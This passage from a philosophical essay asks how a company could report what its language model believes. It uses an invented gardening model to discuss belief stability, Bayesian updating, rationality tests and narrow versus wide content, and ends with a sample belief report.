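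A single direction may not be enough to state what a model believes across settings, because the one that Lampinen and colleagues found stopped tracking the truth about chakras during a conversation. A pair of states might work better, with one recording what is true and the other recording who is speaking. Othello-GPT similarly combines information about whose disc is on a square with information about whose turn it is.

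Requiring a single state for *belief* would be too strict, as Herrmann and Levinstein accept in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The requirement is more useful for telling whether a profile describes one belief or combines several. Even when a profile describes one belief, it describes how strongly the state $z_p$ affects what M does in each setting, not the content of the belief. The content of $z_p$ is that the moon makes no difference to seeds.

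### One set of beliefs and different evidence

M's confidence might also vary because it has different evidence in different settings. A sensible person's confidence changes too when she hears a good argument. On the standard Bayesian view, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss briefly, someone who learns $E$ should move from her old credences $P_0$ to

$$P_1(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$$

We can use this to check whether the long argument justified M's change of mind. M's confidence in $p_2$ fell from .90 (odds of 9 to 1) to .30 (odds of 3 to 7). For that drop to be reasonable, what the customer said would have to be 21 times as likely if $p_2$ were false as if it were true. A large field trial might be evidence of that strength. But someone who sows by the moon would probably say much the same things whether or not it worked, so M gave the argument far too much weight. Role play is even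 less reasonable as an update, because a request to play a gardener isn't evidence about seeds.

Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to make such changes over time a test for having beliefs, because philosophers disagree about whether even people must update this way. They suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, so that new information doesn't generally make a model drop its beliefs.

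Bryan Wilder, who writes about what he calls "LLM psychology", relies more on the idea of rationality. He thinks it is useful to credit a system with beliefs if knowing what it believes in one situation helps us predict what it will do in another. Predictability isn't enough, because plenty of predictable systems have no beliefs. We also need a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do, since sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could make sense of *any* behaviour. When a model's outputs under different prompts can't all be reasonable together, he asks whether the model might be a platform that simulates several agents, or one agent with incoherent beliefs.

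For simple decisions, Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin use a more exact test. A belief should sum up all the information an agent has about something it is unsure of. So once we know what the agent believes, $b$, learning the true state of affairs, $s$, shouldn't help us predict its action, $a$:

$$P(a \mid b, s) = P(a \mid b)$$

Suppose M reports a 30% chance of frost every evening, but tells customers to cover their plants mainly on the evenings when frost comes. Then M's advice reflects some information that its 30% leaves out, and the company shouldn't enter .3 in its table as M's confidence. According to Wilder, strong language models come fairly close to passing this test on simple tasks, though he thinks the test needs to be extended to more complicated ones.

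### Narrow enough for a deployment

A report of a model's belief should also specify how much the belief's content depends on the model's surroundings. Stich gives a realistic example in *A Content Theory of Belief*. British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" differently, so a British speaker who says "Chicory is bitter" may be talking about what Americans call endive.

Suppose a British customer and an American customer send M identical prompts asking whether chicory is bitter. The two instances are duplicates, and both are in a state that M would express as "chicory is bitter". If M's word "chicory" refers to whatever the customer's does, the two states are about different vegetables. The content is therefore narrow relative to the company's British customers, but not relative to all its customers.

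The company can easily deal with this by adding each customer's country to the prompt. The two instances would then no longer be duplicates, because the difference in their surroundings would also appear in their text. As long as the countries are correct, every instance with "UK" in its prompt would refer to the same vegetable, so the content of its state would be narrow relative to all the company's customers.

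If it doesn't know where its customers live, it could use what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *subtraction strategy*, which comes from Curtis Brown. We start with all the contents of a state and remove those that some duplicate would lack. For example, someone who sees an apple also sees the side facing her. If someone had cut away the rest of the apple, she could be in the same internal state and see that surface without seeing an apple. For M, we would remove the contents about particular vegetables and keep the content *what this customer calls "chicory" is bitter*. That content is accurate for both customers, but it doesn't help an employee decide which seeds to send.

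M's belief about the moon needs no such treatment, because its content is narrow relative to every deployment on Earth, and the company needs nothing more. An externalist would still say that the content is wide, because a duplicate of M on a planet with a different moon would have a belief about that moon.

A belief can be narrow in this sense without being in the stable core, as $p_2$ shows, because relative narrowness concerns only instances with the same text. Narrowness and the stable core can also interact. Suppose that M has confidence .95 in the sentence "This customer has a garden" in every setting. Each instance is talking to a different customer, so the constant confidence doesn't show that M believes one proposition throughout. The instances share a centred content, which is true of an instance if the customer it is talking to has a garden. The company could put this content in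 the stable core, but shouldn't conclude from it that M believes any particular customer has a garden.

### What the report is for

On Stich's account, ordinary belief reports already depend on the speaker's interests, so the worry that choosing settings and weights makes belief a matter of convenience applies to them too. When someone says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", Stich thinks the speaker is saying that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "Lead floats on mercury". The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Which of these matters most depends on the conversation, just as whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba depends on whether people are discussing climate or politics.

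In one of Stich's examples, two quiz show producers want to stop a child called Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what $E$ equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she *knows* that $E = mc^2$. This seems natural to say, because all that matters is what she would answer. If they instead needed someone to solve a physics problem, they would deny that she believed it, because she knows hardly any physics.

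Something similar could happen at the gardening company. The manager in charge of planting plans says that M believes $p_2$, because M chooses the dates that someone who believed it would choose. The manager who handles complaints says that M doesn't believe it, because customers can easily persuade it otherwise. If both managers accept the figures in the table, they agree about how M behaves but are comparing it with a human believer in different respects.

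One objection to this account is that similarity comes in degrees, whereas a belief is either present or absent. Stich replies that being a couch also comes in degrees, even though we don't usually describe things as more or less couch-like. The account also allows some belief reports to be precise. A casual visitor to a gallery may call two portraits "very similar", but an expert who says this about a Rembrandt and a forgery is applying a much stricter standard. A company can likewise make a report about M precise by stating the standard of similarity it used.

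The reporter's purposes affect only the choice of standard. They don't change M's confidence in any setting or determine whether one internal state underlies both its answers and its plans. If researchers found such a state, both managers would have a reason, whatever their interests, to describe M as having one belief that it fails to act on in some settings. Stich is analysing the everyday concept of belief, which he thinks may turn out to apply to nothing.

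### A complete report

A good report about M should therefore identify the system, including the version of its weights, because fine-tuning could change any of the figures. It should list the settings and any weights the company used, describe the evidence, and explain how far the content depends on the surroundings. Chalmers also suggests that an ideal thought log would indicate the mechanism responsible for each attitude. Where nobody has looked for one, the report should mention that too. For $p_2$, the invented company might write:

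> When answering plain questions and when planning gardens with tools, M version 3, considered as a set of weights, believes that the phase of the moon makes no difference to how well seeds grow. Its confidence is .90 in the first setting and .85 in the second. It does not meet our threshold of .8 when playing a gardener who sows by the moon (.20) or after a long argument with a customer (.30). Weighted by how often we use each setting (70%, 20%, 5% and 5%), its average confidence is .825. Our evidence is M's answers in all four settings and the sowing dates it chose when planning, but we have not tested whether the same internal state guides both. The belief's content is wide, because it concerns the Earth's moon, but it is the same in every place where we use M.
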